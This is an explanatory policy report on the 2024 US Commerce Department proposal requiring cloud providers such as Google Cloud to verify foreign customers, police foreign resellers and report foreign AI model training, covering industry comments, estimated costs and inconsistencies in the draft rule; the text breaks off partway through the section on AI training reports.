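# Google Cloud and the 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers verify foreign customers

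## The proposed rule and what is known of Google's response

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule on foreign use of American cloud computing. The rule would have applied to Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business, and its competitors. Each provider would have had to verify the identity of its foreign customers, ensure that its foreign resellers did the same, and report to the government when a foreign customer trained certain large AI models on its machines. Commerce had been consulting on the requirement to identify customers since 2021, when Google Cloud asked the department to reconsider it.

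The rule concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networking and choose the operating system and programs that run on it. The provider owns and maintains the hardware. Customers who buy software as a service instead get a finished application, with limited room to change it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines IaaS broadly in the text of the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The definition includes free trials, virtual servers that share one physical machine, whole machines rented to a single customer, content delivery networks (which keep copies of web pages close to their readers), proxy services, and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a numerical one). It excludes domain name registration, because the registrar supplies no computing resource. BIS chose a broad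 definition to cover the whole range of products that foreign attackers can use against the United States.

### Why Commerce wanted to know who rents the servers

Foreign attackers have used rented US servers to steal trade secrets and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure. Renting suits them because they can abandon a server once an operation is over and rent another, from the same company or a different one. The U.S. Department of Commerce added in its first consultation paper, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), that attackers destroy the evidence before they move. An investigator who traces an intrusion to a machine may therefore find an empty account and, if the provider kept poor records, no usable name attached to it.

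A foreign company can open an account with a US provider and resell the capacity to its own customers, and according to BIS, some of these resellers might not track who those customers are. A subpoena to the US provider may then identify only the reseller. BIS also complained that the quick turnover of servers makes it harder to identify the victims of an attack and help them defend their networks.

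The same companies rent out computing power on the scale needed to train large AI models, and by 2024 BIS had also come to fear that foreign attackers would use it to build models that assist or automate their attacks. Unlike the stolen-data cases, which concern things attackers had already done with US servers, the AI passage in the proposal is about what they could do.

### Two executive orders and three duties

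President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. He relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign economic dealings during a declared national emergency, in this case one declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Section 1 directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person (an individual or entity that is not a United States person) who opens or keeps an IaaS account. Banks have long had similar duties, known as "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Section 2 let the Secretary block or restrict accounts, either for a foreign country where significant numbers of people resell or obtain US services for attacks, or for a particular foreign person with a pattern of doing so.

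The order set a deadline of 18 July 2021 for the proposed regulations, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Commerce missed it, and on 24 September 2021 published a set of questions instead, with answers due by 25 October. Some of the questions were central to the later dispute. Commerce asked whether providers could check foreign customers without putting every American customer through the same process, what information they already collected, and whether they knew who was using capacity sold through resellers. It also asked how European privacy law would affect the records and what security practices should earn a provider an exemption. The department received 21 comments.

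There was no further action for two years, until President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(c) called for providers to report to Commerce when a foreign person uses their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks or other malicious activity online (a "covered AI model"), and to pass on similar reports from their foreign resellers. Section 4.2(d) called for providers to make those resellers verify their own foreign customers.

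The duty to check one's own customers goes back to Trump's order, and the duties over resellers' checks and AI training come from Biden's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined them in a single proposal, gave the public until 29 April 2024 to comment, and expected companies to comply within a year of publishing any final rule. The proposal centred on the Customer Identification Program (CIP), the written KYC procedures that every provider and every foreign reseller would have to keep. In the accompanying press statement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), BIS pointed out that other industries already face similar requirements.

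### Google Cloud in the 2021 consultation

Google Cloud's documented position comes from the trade press. Sara Friedman's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse* appeared in Inside Cybersecurity on 1 November 2021, a week after the consultation closed. It reported that Microsoft and Google Cloud were asking Commerce to "walk back" the plan for new requirements on their IaaS services. According to Friedman (2021), the companies argued that their measures against abuse and intrusion already met the government's stated objectives. She also reported that industry groups supported the two companies' claims about the security of their platforms and the damage that regulation could do to IaaS businesses operating in the United States.

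Friedman reported the two companies' views together, so it is hard to tell which company made which point, or how strongly. The direct quotation she gave in support is from Microsoft, which said it was "concerned" about an order that relied on providers "to verify national identity", given how sophisticated the attackers are. Google Cloud may well have shared that concern.

The argument from existing safeguards suits one of the order's two aims better than the other. Commerce described these aims as deterring foreign attackers from using US services and helping to investigate those who do. A provider that notices an attack coming from a rented server and shuts the server down contributes to the first aim, even if it doesn't know who the renter is. Investigators tend to arrive later, and they need the renter's name. In the consultation, commenters told Commerce that providers collected no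 uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a method of payment. Those details offer little help in tracing someone who has taken trouble to hide, and good abuse detection does not add to them.

Industry groups argued that collecting more data would not help either. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, said in 2021 that anyone skilled enough to launch attacks from US servers is "also sophisticated enough to evade" the data collection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) likewise expected Section 1 to do little to reduce cyber risk. If they were right, collecting more data would not achieve the second aim, and the companies' case for being left alone looks much stronger.

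Many other commenters, however, supported record-keeping across a broad range of services, and commenters generally supported checking the identity of all prospective customers. Some urged Commerce to allow no exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the purpose of the order. Others saw a chance to regain access to domain name registrars' records, which US law enforcement had found harder to get since the European Union's data protection law took effect.

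### What changed between 2021 and 2024

BIS said in January 2024 that it had incorporated many of the comments. Four changes or clarifications would have affected what a company like Google Cloud had to do.

The Chamber of Commerce had read the 2021 order as requiring providers to collect national identification information, along with contact and payment details. BIS's proposed rule did not require providers to collect or verify national identification numbers. BIS said public feedback had led it to believe that such checks would be unduly burdensome and that providers could verify identity without them.

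BIS also proposed that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider would not itself count as a US provider. It agreed with several commenters who had argued that the order was about US services and that extending it to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies would exceed its scope. A Google subsidiary organised abroad would therefore have had no duties as a US provider. US resellers, however, would count as providers in their own right. Commenters had disagreed about how broadly to define a provider. Some wanted the definition to be as broad as possible, while others wanted to exclude firms that sell only finished software or development platforms.

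The remaining two changes gave providers more flexibility. A provider could design a CIP around its own services, customers and risks if it met minimum requirements. It could also apply for an exemption from the CIP duties by showing the Secretary that it ran an adequate programme to combat abuse.

The record does not support crediting Google with these changes, although Friedman's 2021 headline was about the big cloud companies' call for a "risk-based approach". BIS attributed the changes to "commenters" and "public feedback" and did not tie any of them to Google. The ideas behind two of the four changes also predated the comments. The 2021 order had already allowed the Secretary to exempt providers that follow good security practice, and in 2024 BIS added a procedure for applying. The consultation paper had included a question about a "blended" scheme, with a short list of fixed minimum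 checks and the rest left to each provider's judgement, which is close to what BIS later proposed.

BIS also did not grant Google Cloud and Microsoft's main request. It kept the duty to verify foreign customers, and by the time the proposal appeared, the second executive order had added the duties on resellers and AI training. Google Cloud's 2021 objection was to a plan for customer checks, two years before a president asked for reports on AI training, so it does not establish the company's view of those reports.

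### The 2024 comments

The text of Google's 2024 letter to Commerce was not available for this account, which is based on the proposed rule, press reports, Google's public statements, and filings by trade associations and other commenters. The account therefore leaves open what Google asked for in 2024 and whether the company repeated its 2021 position.

The law firm Akin Gump, in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), counted 522 submissions on the proposed rule, while Friedman (2024), in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, put the number at nearly 500. The 2021 and 2024 consultations shared a docket number, so a count of the whole docket might include the 21 comments from 2021, which could explain some of the difference. By either count, the 2024 consultation drew more than twenty times as many comments as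 the 2021 one.

Akin Gump reported that some commenters already used various security measures and thought further safeguards would bring undue cost, but it did not name them. Their view sounds like Google Cloud's in 2021, but also like most of the industry's. Friedman's report singled out BSA, which wanted a narrower rule aimed at foreign ownership, and Amazon Web Services, which raised security problems with the requirements. Microsoft filed its own comment on 29 April, and Friedman reported that it called for removing "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

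Trade associations supplied much of the detailed criticism. On the closing day for comments, eleven of them sent a joint letter to the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). They wanted Commerce to focus on programmes against abuse instead of customer identification, and to move the AI reporting duty into a separate rule. Several signatories also filed longer comments of their own, including CCIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition).

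Seven of the eleven signatories appear in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025): the four just named, the Information Technology Industry Council, the National Foreign Trade Council and the Alliance for Digital Innovation. The other four signatories do not, and neither does BSA. The list is weak evidence of membership because it dates from the year after the comments and covers organisations that receive the largest contributions from Google's US policy team, including the American Civil Liberties Union. CCIA is the only association whose own material confirms a link. Its *Board of Directors & Executives* includes a Google representative, but the page is undated and cannot show who sat on the board in April 2024.

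Even if Google had a seat on CCIA's board, the association's arguments would not be Google's. CCIA's filing, *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), cites a Google Cloud blog post about a favourable security ranking as evidence that the association's members know how to protect their platforms, but attributes no opinion on the rule to Google. Google wrote more generally in its 2023 environmental report that sponsoring or working with an outside organisation does not mean endorsing that organisation's entire agenda.

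## Verifying who the customer is

The customer checks, which Google Cloud had asked Commerce to reconsider in 2021, would begin before an account opened. Under every Customer Identification Program (CIP), BIS would require providers to collect at least the customer's name, address, means and source of payment (including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses), email address, telephone number, and the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses the account. Providers would also log the date and time of each access.

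BIS was inconsistent about who would have to supply this information. According to the preamble, which explains the proposal, every existing and prospective customer would. In the regulatory text, the full list applies only to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Providers would still have to ask everyone else enough to establish that they are US persons, but could choose the questions.

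Next the provider decides whether the customer is foreign. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. A French tourist who rents a server while in Chicago therefore counts as a US person. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account. The provider must use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the identity of anyone who claims to be a US person.

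The provider has to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows the identity of each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner. It can examine documents, use other methods described in its CIP, or both. It should finish verification before opening the account, although BIS also allowed for customers who use an account while checks continue, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The CIP has to specify when the provider will refuse an applicant, when it will close or monitor an account after failed checks, and what a legitimate customer who fails them can do.

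The provider would keep the identifying information, a copy or description of any documents, and the results of its checks for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Once a year, it would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed its CIP, updated it for new products and threats, and counted the customers it could not verify. It would also report how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified and when it would shut them down. Commerce could require the provider to hand over its CIP within ten days, or request an audit.

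A provider that failed to run a customer identification program or file its certification would risk a civil penalty of the greater of $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations could lead to a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties.

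### When an American account acquires a foreign owner

Suppose two Americans each own half of a Delaware software company that rents servers from Google Cloud. Once the provider has established that the company and both owners are US persons, it has nothing more to verify. A year later, a Canadian who lives in Toronto buys 30 percent of the company. She is now a foreign beneficial owner, because a beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. The company is still a US person, but the provider has to collect her details and verify her identity. If she had bought 20 percent, the provider would have to do this only if she exercised "substantial control" over the company. BIS invited comments on that phrase.

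If the buyer is an investment fund, the provider also has to find out whether someone behind the fund owns or controls a quarter of the company, because only an individual can be a beneficial owner. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, cloud providers and domain registrars, told Commerce that providers rarely if ever ask for such information. Most of it is not public, and customers may consider it commercially sensitive.

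The provider also depends on the company to report the sale. BIS wanted each CIP to require customers to report new beneficial owners. But the regulatory text exempts accounts held entirely by US persons, and it is unclear whether the Delaware company would have had to report the change.

### What Commerce expected it to cost

BIS estimated that each identity check would take an operations manager 20 minutes. At $118 an hour, twice the average wage to allow for benefits and overheads, each check would cost about $39. The total cost also depends on how many firms and accounts the rule would cover, which BIS did not know.

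| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms running a CIP | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Annual cost of checks, all firms | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Annual cost of updating CIPs, all firms | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Total annual cost, including reseller and AI duties | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

BIS based its low estimate on a core group of 25 providers and assumed that a fifth of them already had adequate procedures. The high estimate also includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS conceded that most of them probably do not sell IaaS.

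The range is too wide to reveal much about any one company, and even the high figures look too low for a company like Google Cloud. BIS observed that four large providers dominate the market, yet it assumed that no firm would have more than 1,000 new accounts a year to check. It did not count checks on existing customers, whom the preamble would also cover. Its tables include the cost of managers' and lawyers' time but not that of the engineers who would have to rebuild the sign-up process. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that this rebuilding would take a smaller company at least a year and cost more than $1 million.

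The Coalition also cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review. That comparison is weaker because bank reviews probably go deeper than the minimum BIS proposed, and because the Coalition itself doubts, elsewhere in the same filing, that financial KYC is a useful model for cloud providers.

BIS said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity official in the Obama administration, had noted earlier in The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* that KYC rules cost the financial industry billions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought such spending on cloud security might be justified, but wanted to know whether a cheaper method would achieve the same goal.

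### Objections to collecting the data

Cost also depends on which products count. BIS's definition of IaaS requires that the customer can run software "that is not predefined", yet its examples include content delivery networks and proxy services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that customers of these services do not run their own software on them, and the wording of the definition gives this objection some support. The coalition also warned that the rule could reach blogging platforms and even websites with a comment box. This is less convincing, because the definition requires the provider to supply fundamental computing resources. Google Cloud's rented servers would be covered under any reading, but the outcome of the dispute would have determined how many of Google's other products needed customer checks.

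CCIA objected that a provider can identify its foreign customers only by verifying every customer. It argued that requiring this would exceed Commerce's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not cover transactions with no foreign interest. It added that Congress had barred the use of the Act to regulate the flow of information across borders, even indirectly, and that a rule covering content delivery networks would regulate that flow.

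BIS did not discuss either limit in the proposal. The first argument is stronger if providers must collect the full list from every American, as stated in the preamble, than if they only need to ask enough to establish that a customer is a US person. The second argument would matter less if BIS narrowed the definition of IaaS.

Privacy groups were concerned about what providers would do with the evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, expected providers to demand passports or green cards from Americans and keep copies in case of an audit. It argued that a driving licence would not be enough, since foreign visitors can obtain one. This overlooks that the definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, but location is hard to prove online, and a nervous provider might ask for a passport anyway. The group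 wanted the rule to list acceptable evidence and make providers destroy it promptly after confirming that a customer was a US person. BIS had already asked whether it should require secure deletion for accounts held exclusively by US persons.

The Center called the proposal to keep records for two years disproportionate because it would apply to all foreign customers, whatever risk they posed, and warned that the stored records would attract hackers. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* also opposed making the collection of personal data a condition of service. Both CCIA and the Center saw a conflict with European privacy law, which bars companies from holding more personal data than they need. BIS maintained that the law either did not protect the information or allowed an exemption, but did not specify which information was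 unprotected and which was exempt.

Microsoft took a more selective position. When the proposal appeared, its head of government affairs, Fred Humphries, welcomed Commerce's work in a post quoted in FedScoop's *Commerce proposes rule aimed at protecting cloud services from foreign cyber threats*. He supported KYC requirements for providers of AI infrastructure, but for IaaS providers he endorsed "cybersecurity best practice requirements". Three months later, according to Friedman, the company asked Commerce to minimise the data that IaaS providers would have to collect from customers. These statements are compatible, since Microsoft could accept identity checks for customers who rent computing power for AI while opposing the same checks for everyone who rents a server.

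### Whether attackers would pass the checks

The checks may not work well enough to justify these costs. The Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, predicted in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) that attackers would recruit Americans as front men, or invent American personas and sign up from a US IP address. It thought the requirement would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state attackers. Other attackers would not need to open an account. The institute's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a criminal market in stolen credentials for existing accounts, many of them dormant. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that hides its attacks behind hijacked routers and security cameras.

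Industry groups relied heavily on a report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives. The working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that nobody can distinguish foreign from domestic users quickly and accurately on a large scale. It also concluded that rules aimed only at foreigners would give attackers more reason to pose as Americans, and that know-your-customer (KYC) rules would be "unlikely to decrease" the abuse.

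There are reasons to discount this finding somewhat. Amazon's chief security officer co-wrote the report, as The Record noted, and Amazon would have had to comply with the rule. NSTAC also admitted that it had seen no rigorous studies of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. It was also assessing a requirement to collect national identification information, which BIS later dropped. Dropping that requirement probably strengthens the critics' case, though, because a check without an identity number should be easier to fool.

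A senior Biden administration official told The Record that "responsible companies understand who their customers are" in most industries. That argument is about what companies owe the public, not whether the checks would work. BIS acknowledged the claim that they would fail in its proposal but did not rebut it directly. Its answer can only be inferred from the rule's purposes and design. One purpose was to help law enforcement obtain records, and a check can help with that even if the attacker passes it. Someone who signs up under a false French name still leaves a payment trail and a log of IP addresses, which investigators can compare with those from other attacks. BIS also let providers base their procedures on risk, so they could look harder at the kinds of account attackers prefer.

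This is a reasonable answer to attackers who register as foreigners, but it does much less about those who pose as Americans. Once a provider accepts that a customer is a US person, the rule no longer requires the identity check or the two-year file. If that customer turned out to be an attacker, investigators would have only the records the provider had kept for its own purposes, much as they did before. The rule's effect on these attackers therefore depends on how thoroughly providers check claims to be American. More thorough checks mean collecting more data from actual Americans, which CCIA and the Center for Democracy & Technology objected to.

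The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to resolve this conflict in the customer's favour. It proposed exempting mass-market products and, for other products, letting providers treat anyone who signed up from a US IP address as a US person. The Coalition had also argued that attackers would defeat the rule by disguising their location. Its proposal would have spared Americans paperwork, but it would also have made that disguise more effective, because a foreign attacker who signed up through a US IP address could be treated as a US person.

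The evasion argument therefore applies strongly to capable states and organised criminals, but less to careless attackers. Neither side produced figures on how many attackers are in each group.

### The exemption for preventing abuse

Under the BIS proposal, a provider would need an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP) to be exempt from the CIP duties, and even then it would have to report AI training. The provider would list "red flags" of possible malicious activity, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account behaviour or a warning from a victim. It would have to watch for these, respond by monitoring or closing accounts where appropriate, and keep the list up to date. A board or senior manager would have to approve the programme. When deciding on an exemption, the Secretary would also consider whether the provider shared data through a consortium and voluntarily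 gave investigators forensic information.

Industry preferred this approach because it resembled what the large providers said they were already doing. CCIA wanted the ADP to become the main method of dealing with abuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce went further, asking the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and promote good security practice instead. The approach also answers part of the evasion argument, because a provider that watches for suspicious behaviour can catch an attacker whose identity documents appear valid. It is less useful to investigators trying to identify a customer, since forensic records may show what a rented machine did but not who rented it.

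The Institute for Security and Technology agreed that the ADP should be the default, but thought that companies would hesitate to choose it as drafted. Building one would take time, especially through a consortium, and the one-year deadline for a CIP would still apply in the meantime. The institute asked BIS to pause the deadline for providers making a good-faith effort. It also wanted BIS to specify the minimum elements of an ADP, so that applicants would know what they had to show. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that the requirements were so extensive and vague that an ADP could be more burdensome than a CIP. It also noted that providers would need to collect identity documents to spot suspicious ones.

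Even a provider that won an exemption could not rely on keeping it, because the Secretary could revoke it at any time. CCIA complained that BIS had provided for neither notice nor appeal. A provider without a CIP would be in breach as soon as it lost its exemption, and the Institute for Security and Technology asked that it first get a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Without that assurance, a cautious provider might have built a CIP anyway in case it lost the exemption, which would then have been of little benefit.

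## Foreign resellers and the risk of losing foreign customers

A provider could verify all its customers and still not know who was using its servers, because some of those customers may be foreign resellers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that the company that owns the servers may have no reason to hold the end customers' contact or payment details.

Under the BIS proposal, the provider would verify the reseller like any other foreign customer, and the reseller would verify its own customers under its own CIP. The provider would be responsible to Commerce for the reseller's CIP. According to Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), a law firm's guide for clients, the reseller's CIP would probably be a "pushdown" of the provider's own, as in partnerships between banks and financial technology firms.

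The definition of a foreign reseller covers any foreign person who opens an IaaS account to supply the service, in whole or in part, to someone else. The Coalition wanted Commerce to confirm that a company is not a reseller if it rents servers to run its own application and sells access to that application. The wording already supports this reading, since a reseller account is one opened to pass on "those products", and a finished application is a different product. A provider's own foreign subsidiary is harder to exclude. A Google subsidiary organised abroad would not be a US provider, but it would still fit the definition of a foreign reseller if it held an account to sell access to its parent's servers to local customers.

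### What providers would have to do about resellers

A provider would violate the proposed rule by continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that did not keep and apply a customer identification program (CIP). Before supplying a new reseller, the provider would have to certify that reseller's CIP to Commerce. It would have to certify each reseller's CIP again every year and give Commerce a list of all its foreign resellers.

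The Coalition feared that resellers would have to share their closely guarded customer lists with their suppliers. Under the regulatory text, the certification form covers the reseller's procedures, the number of its customers and details of accounts it has not verified, but does not require a list of customers' names. The provider would receive names mainly through the separate reports on AI training.

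If Commerce asked for a reseller's Customer Identification Program (CIP), the provider would have ten calendar days to produce it. Both the preamble and the regulatory text give this deadline, and the regulatory text would also require the provider to keep copies of its resellers' CIPs. If Commerce found a CIP inadequate, it would tell the provider what was wrong and set a reasonable time to fix it.

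The drafting is less consistent elsewhere. One provision requires resellers to keep checking customers' details after an account opens, but two others leave this out of what a reseller's CIP must contain. There is a more serious mismatch over what happens when a provider receives evidence of a problem.

| | Preamble | Regulatory text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that triggers the duty | The reseller has failed to keep or apply a CIP, or there is malicious activity | The reseller has failed to keep or apply a CIP, or has not made good-faith efforts to prevent malicious activity |
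| What the provider must close | Accounts associated with the malicious activity | The reseller's account (the provider must "take steps to close" it) |
| When the relationship must end | Within 30 calendar days | Within 30 calendar days, if the provider knows the reseller has not fixed the problem or if continuing otherwise increases the risk of malicious use |

Companies would have to follow the regulatory text. Unlike the preamble, it does not treat an attack by one of a reseller's customers as automatically triggering the duty. Once the duty applies, the provider has to start closing the reseller's whole account, not just the part the attacker used. The text does not make clear when the 30 days begin.

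### One abusive customer among 400

Suppose the rule is in force and a reseller in Portugal rents a US provider's servers to 400 customers. On 3 March, an American hospital tells the provider that someone has used one of those servers to break into the hospital's network. The provider can see that the server belongs to the reseller's account but does not know who rented it, so it asks the reseller.

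If the reseller produces the customer's file the next day, shows that it made the required checks and shuts the server down, the provider would still have to report the attack and end its relationship with the reseller by 2 April under the preamble. Under the regulatory text, the provider probably would not have to, because the reseller had applied its CIP and acted in good faith. The other 399 customers could stay unless continuing the relationship "otherwise increases the risk" of abuse. That could be true of almost any reseller that has just found an attacker among its customers.

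If the reseller has no file because it never ran the checks, the provider must take steps to close the reseller's account and, where relevant, report the attack to the authorities. If the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it must also end the relationship within 30 days, or by 2 April if the period starts with the hospital's warning. The reseller might verify all its remaining customers by 20 March and ask to stay. The text seems to allow this, because termination depends on a failure to fix the problem, but it also requires the provider to start closing the account as soon as the evidence arrives.

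Once the account closes, 399 lawful customers lose their servers. The proposal gives them no notice, no time to move their data and no right to transfer to the provider directly. They could apply to the provider or another of its resellers and go through that company's identity checks, or they could switch to a company outside the United States.

The provider has good reason to cut the reseller off quickly, because it risks penalties under the rule for keeping a bad reseller but not for dropping a good one. The reseller might still sue for breach of contract, and BIS asked for comments on the contractual difficulties of ending these relationships.

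A reseller could avoid these requirements if it ran its own ADP and Commerce granted the provider an exemption for that reseller. An exemption for the provider's own ADP might not cover resellers, because the provisions describing it lift the provider's duties towards its direct customers but do not list the section on foreign resellers.

### What investigators would gain

BIS said that foreign resellers might not track who their customers are, and it asked what checks US providers already required of them. Mayer Brown stated that resellers generally do not track their customers' identity, but cited no evidence.

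Under the rule, foreign resellers would keep a file on each customer, which they may not do now, but the files would stay abroad. The provider would have to hold only the reseller's written procedures and the information for its certifications. A subpoena to the provider might therefore still produce only the reseller's name, the problem BIS set out to solve. A provider could avoid this by writing a right to see customer files into its contracts with resellers. Otherwise, investigators would need the reseller's cooperation or help from its government.

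BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there are, because providers treat that information as proprietary. It assumed that between a quarter and three-quarters of providers had at least one, and that each of these would spend $15,730 educating its resellers, however many it had. A provider with 100 resellers would have about $157 for each, the amount BIS allowed for one hour of a lawyer's time. The estimate leaves out the resellers' own costs, which foreign companies would bear.

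### Special measures against a country or a company

The proposal would also implement the power in Trump's 2021 order to block or restrict accounts for a whole foreign country or a named foreign person. The Secretary of Commerce could use these "special measures" only with reasonable grounds to conclude that the country or person met the order's test. The test for a country requires a "significant number" of resellers or users, but BIS did not define that term.

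The Secretary would have to consider different factors in each case. For a country, they are:

- evidence that attackers obtained US services there, including through resellers
- how far the country is a source of attacks
- whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States (an agreement to help with each other's investigations), and how well US officials have fared in getting information from it

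The Secretary would consider how much a named person uses US services for attacks or supplies them to attackers, how much the services that person supplies are used for legitimate business, and whether a milder step would be enough.

The Secretary would have to consider harm to legitimate business in a targeted country only when choosing the measure. The Secretary would then also have to weigh any significant competitive disadvantage for US providers and effects on national security, investigations, supply chains, foreign policy and public health. The Secretary would also have to consult the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

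The Secretary could still block lawful customers. A ban on accounts from Portugal would affect every company there that rents from a US provider, including those that had never dealt with the reseller in the example.

The preamble and the regulatory text also differ on timing. According to the preamble, a measure takes effect 30 days after publication. Under the regulatory text, providers have at least 180 days before they must act, and the measure expires after 365 days unless Commerce extends it, so it might bind providers for only 185 days. The longer notice would help lawful customers move, but it would also give attackers the extra time.

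### Whether lawful customers would leave

Some commenters had warned in 2021 that the threat of special measures would send foreign customers to companies based elsewhere. In 2024, Amazon Web Services, a competitor of Google Cloud, made a similar argument against the proposed rule, warning that it would harm national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" and to less secure computers on their own premises (quoted in Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The quoted passage gives no figures to support this prediction.

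The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, explained how US providers might lose foreign customers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*. Providers would have to check identity documents and business registrations remotely, by hand and in many languages, so new customers would wait longer for an account. Customers already worried about US government access to their data would have another reason for concern. Foreign governments might also use the rule to justify restrictions on American companies.

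ITIF based the last prediction on precedents. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and ITIF reported that France and other European Union members had used it to justify rules against US technology firms. ITIF's main example was SecNumCloud, a French security label whose conditions effectively stop foreign cloud companies from qualifying as "trusted".

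This is reasonable evidence that European governments act on fears of American access to data. It is much weaker evidence that customers choose to leave, and ITIF gave no figures for customers lost. The comparison with the CLOUD Act is also imperfect, because the US government can use that law to obtain data customers store, while the proposed rule mainly concerned records of customers' identities. Apart from the AI training reports, providers would not routinely have sent customers' names to the government.

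The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected the effect to be strongest among business customers, who would have to disclose their ownership to a US provider but not to its foreign competitors. It said those competitors might also charge less because they would avoid the compliance costs. This is plausible for a new customer comparing providers, but an established one would have to weigh the paperwork against the cost of moving its systems. Resellers may be the most likely to leave, because buying from a provider outside the United States would spare them from running a CIP and from the risk of losing all their US capacity because of one bad customer.

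The Bureau of Industry and Security did not include such losses in its cost estimate. It assumed that foreign resellers would comply and expected no impact beyond compliance costs. It also expected to give providers up to a year to explain the requirements to their resellers and collect information from them, though this period appears only in the preamble. A year would help providers renegotiate contracts, but customers who objected to the checks would probably still object afterward.

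Amazon's claim about security depends partly on which customers leave. According to Mayer Brown, attackers may prefer US servers because these servers are reliable, arouse less suspicion and come under different surveillance rules from servers abroad. Attackers who moved elsewhere would lose those advantages, which Commerce could count as a success, but losing lawful customers would bring no such benefit. Once attackers had moved, US providers could also no longer detect their attacks and shut them down.

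Providers also learn about attacks from their foreign traffic. ITIF cited Google Cloud, which in 2022 blocked an attempt to overwhelm a service with 46 million requests a second, partly because it noticed simultaneous traffic spikes from four countries. ITIF was arguing that security data should flow freely across borders, and it did not attribute any view of the rule to Google. There is no known public statement by Google about foreign resellers or the loss of foreign customers under this rule.

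For some AI customers, a separate Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule has since made switching to a foreign provider less useful. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed licences for advanced chips used to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from evading chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not escape the controls just by moving from an American provider to a foreign one that used the same American chips. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have bound only US providers and, through them,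 their resellers.

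## Reporting foreign AI training

The duty to report AI training was the closest of the 2024 proposal's three duties to these chip controls. A US provider would have had to report to Commerce whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security took its definition of knowledge from US export controls. That definition covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer such awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them.

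Providers would have had to report any foreign customer that trained a qualifying model, regardless of the customer's country or any sign of bad intent. They would not have needed permission to serve the customer, who could have started training without waiting for a response.

BIS gave four examples of covered transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing services, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In the third, a US company is training a modest model for a foreign client when it finds that the model will meet the technical conditions, which makes the job reportable. In the last, a US company trains a foreign client's model on equipment in a building owned by someone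 else, and the US company has to report the training.

### What the provider would report, and when

The preamble describes a short report, with the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. The regulatory text requires considerably more:

- the same identifying details that a CIP requires, along with the customer's ultimate beneficial owner and the place the training request came from
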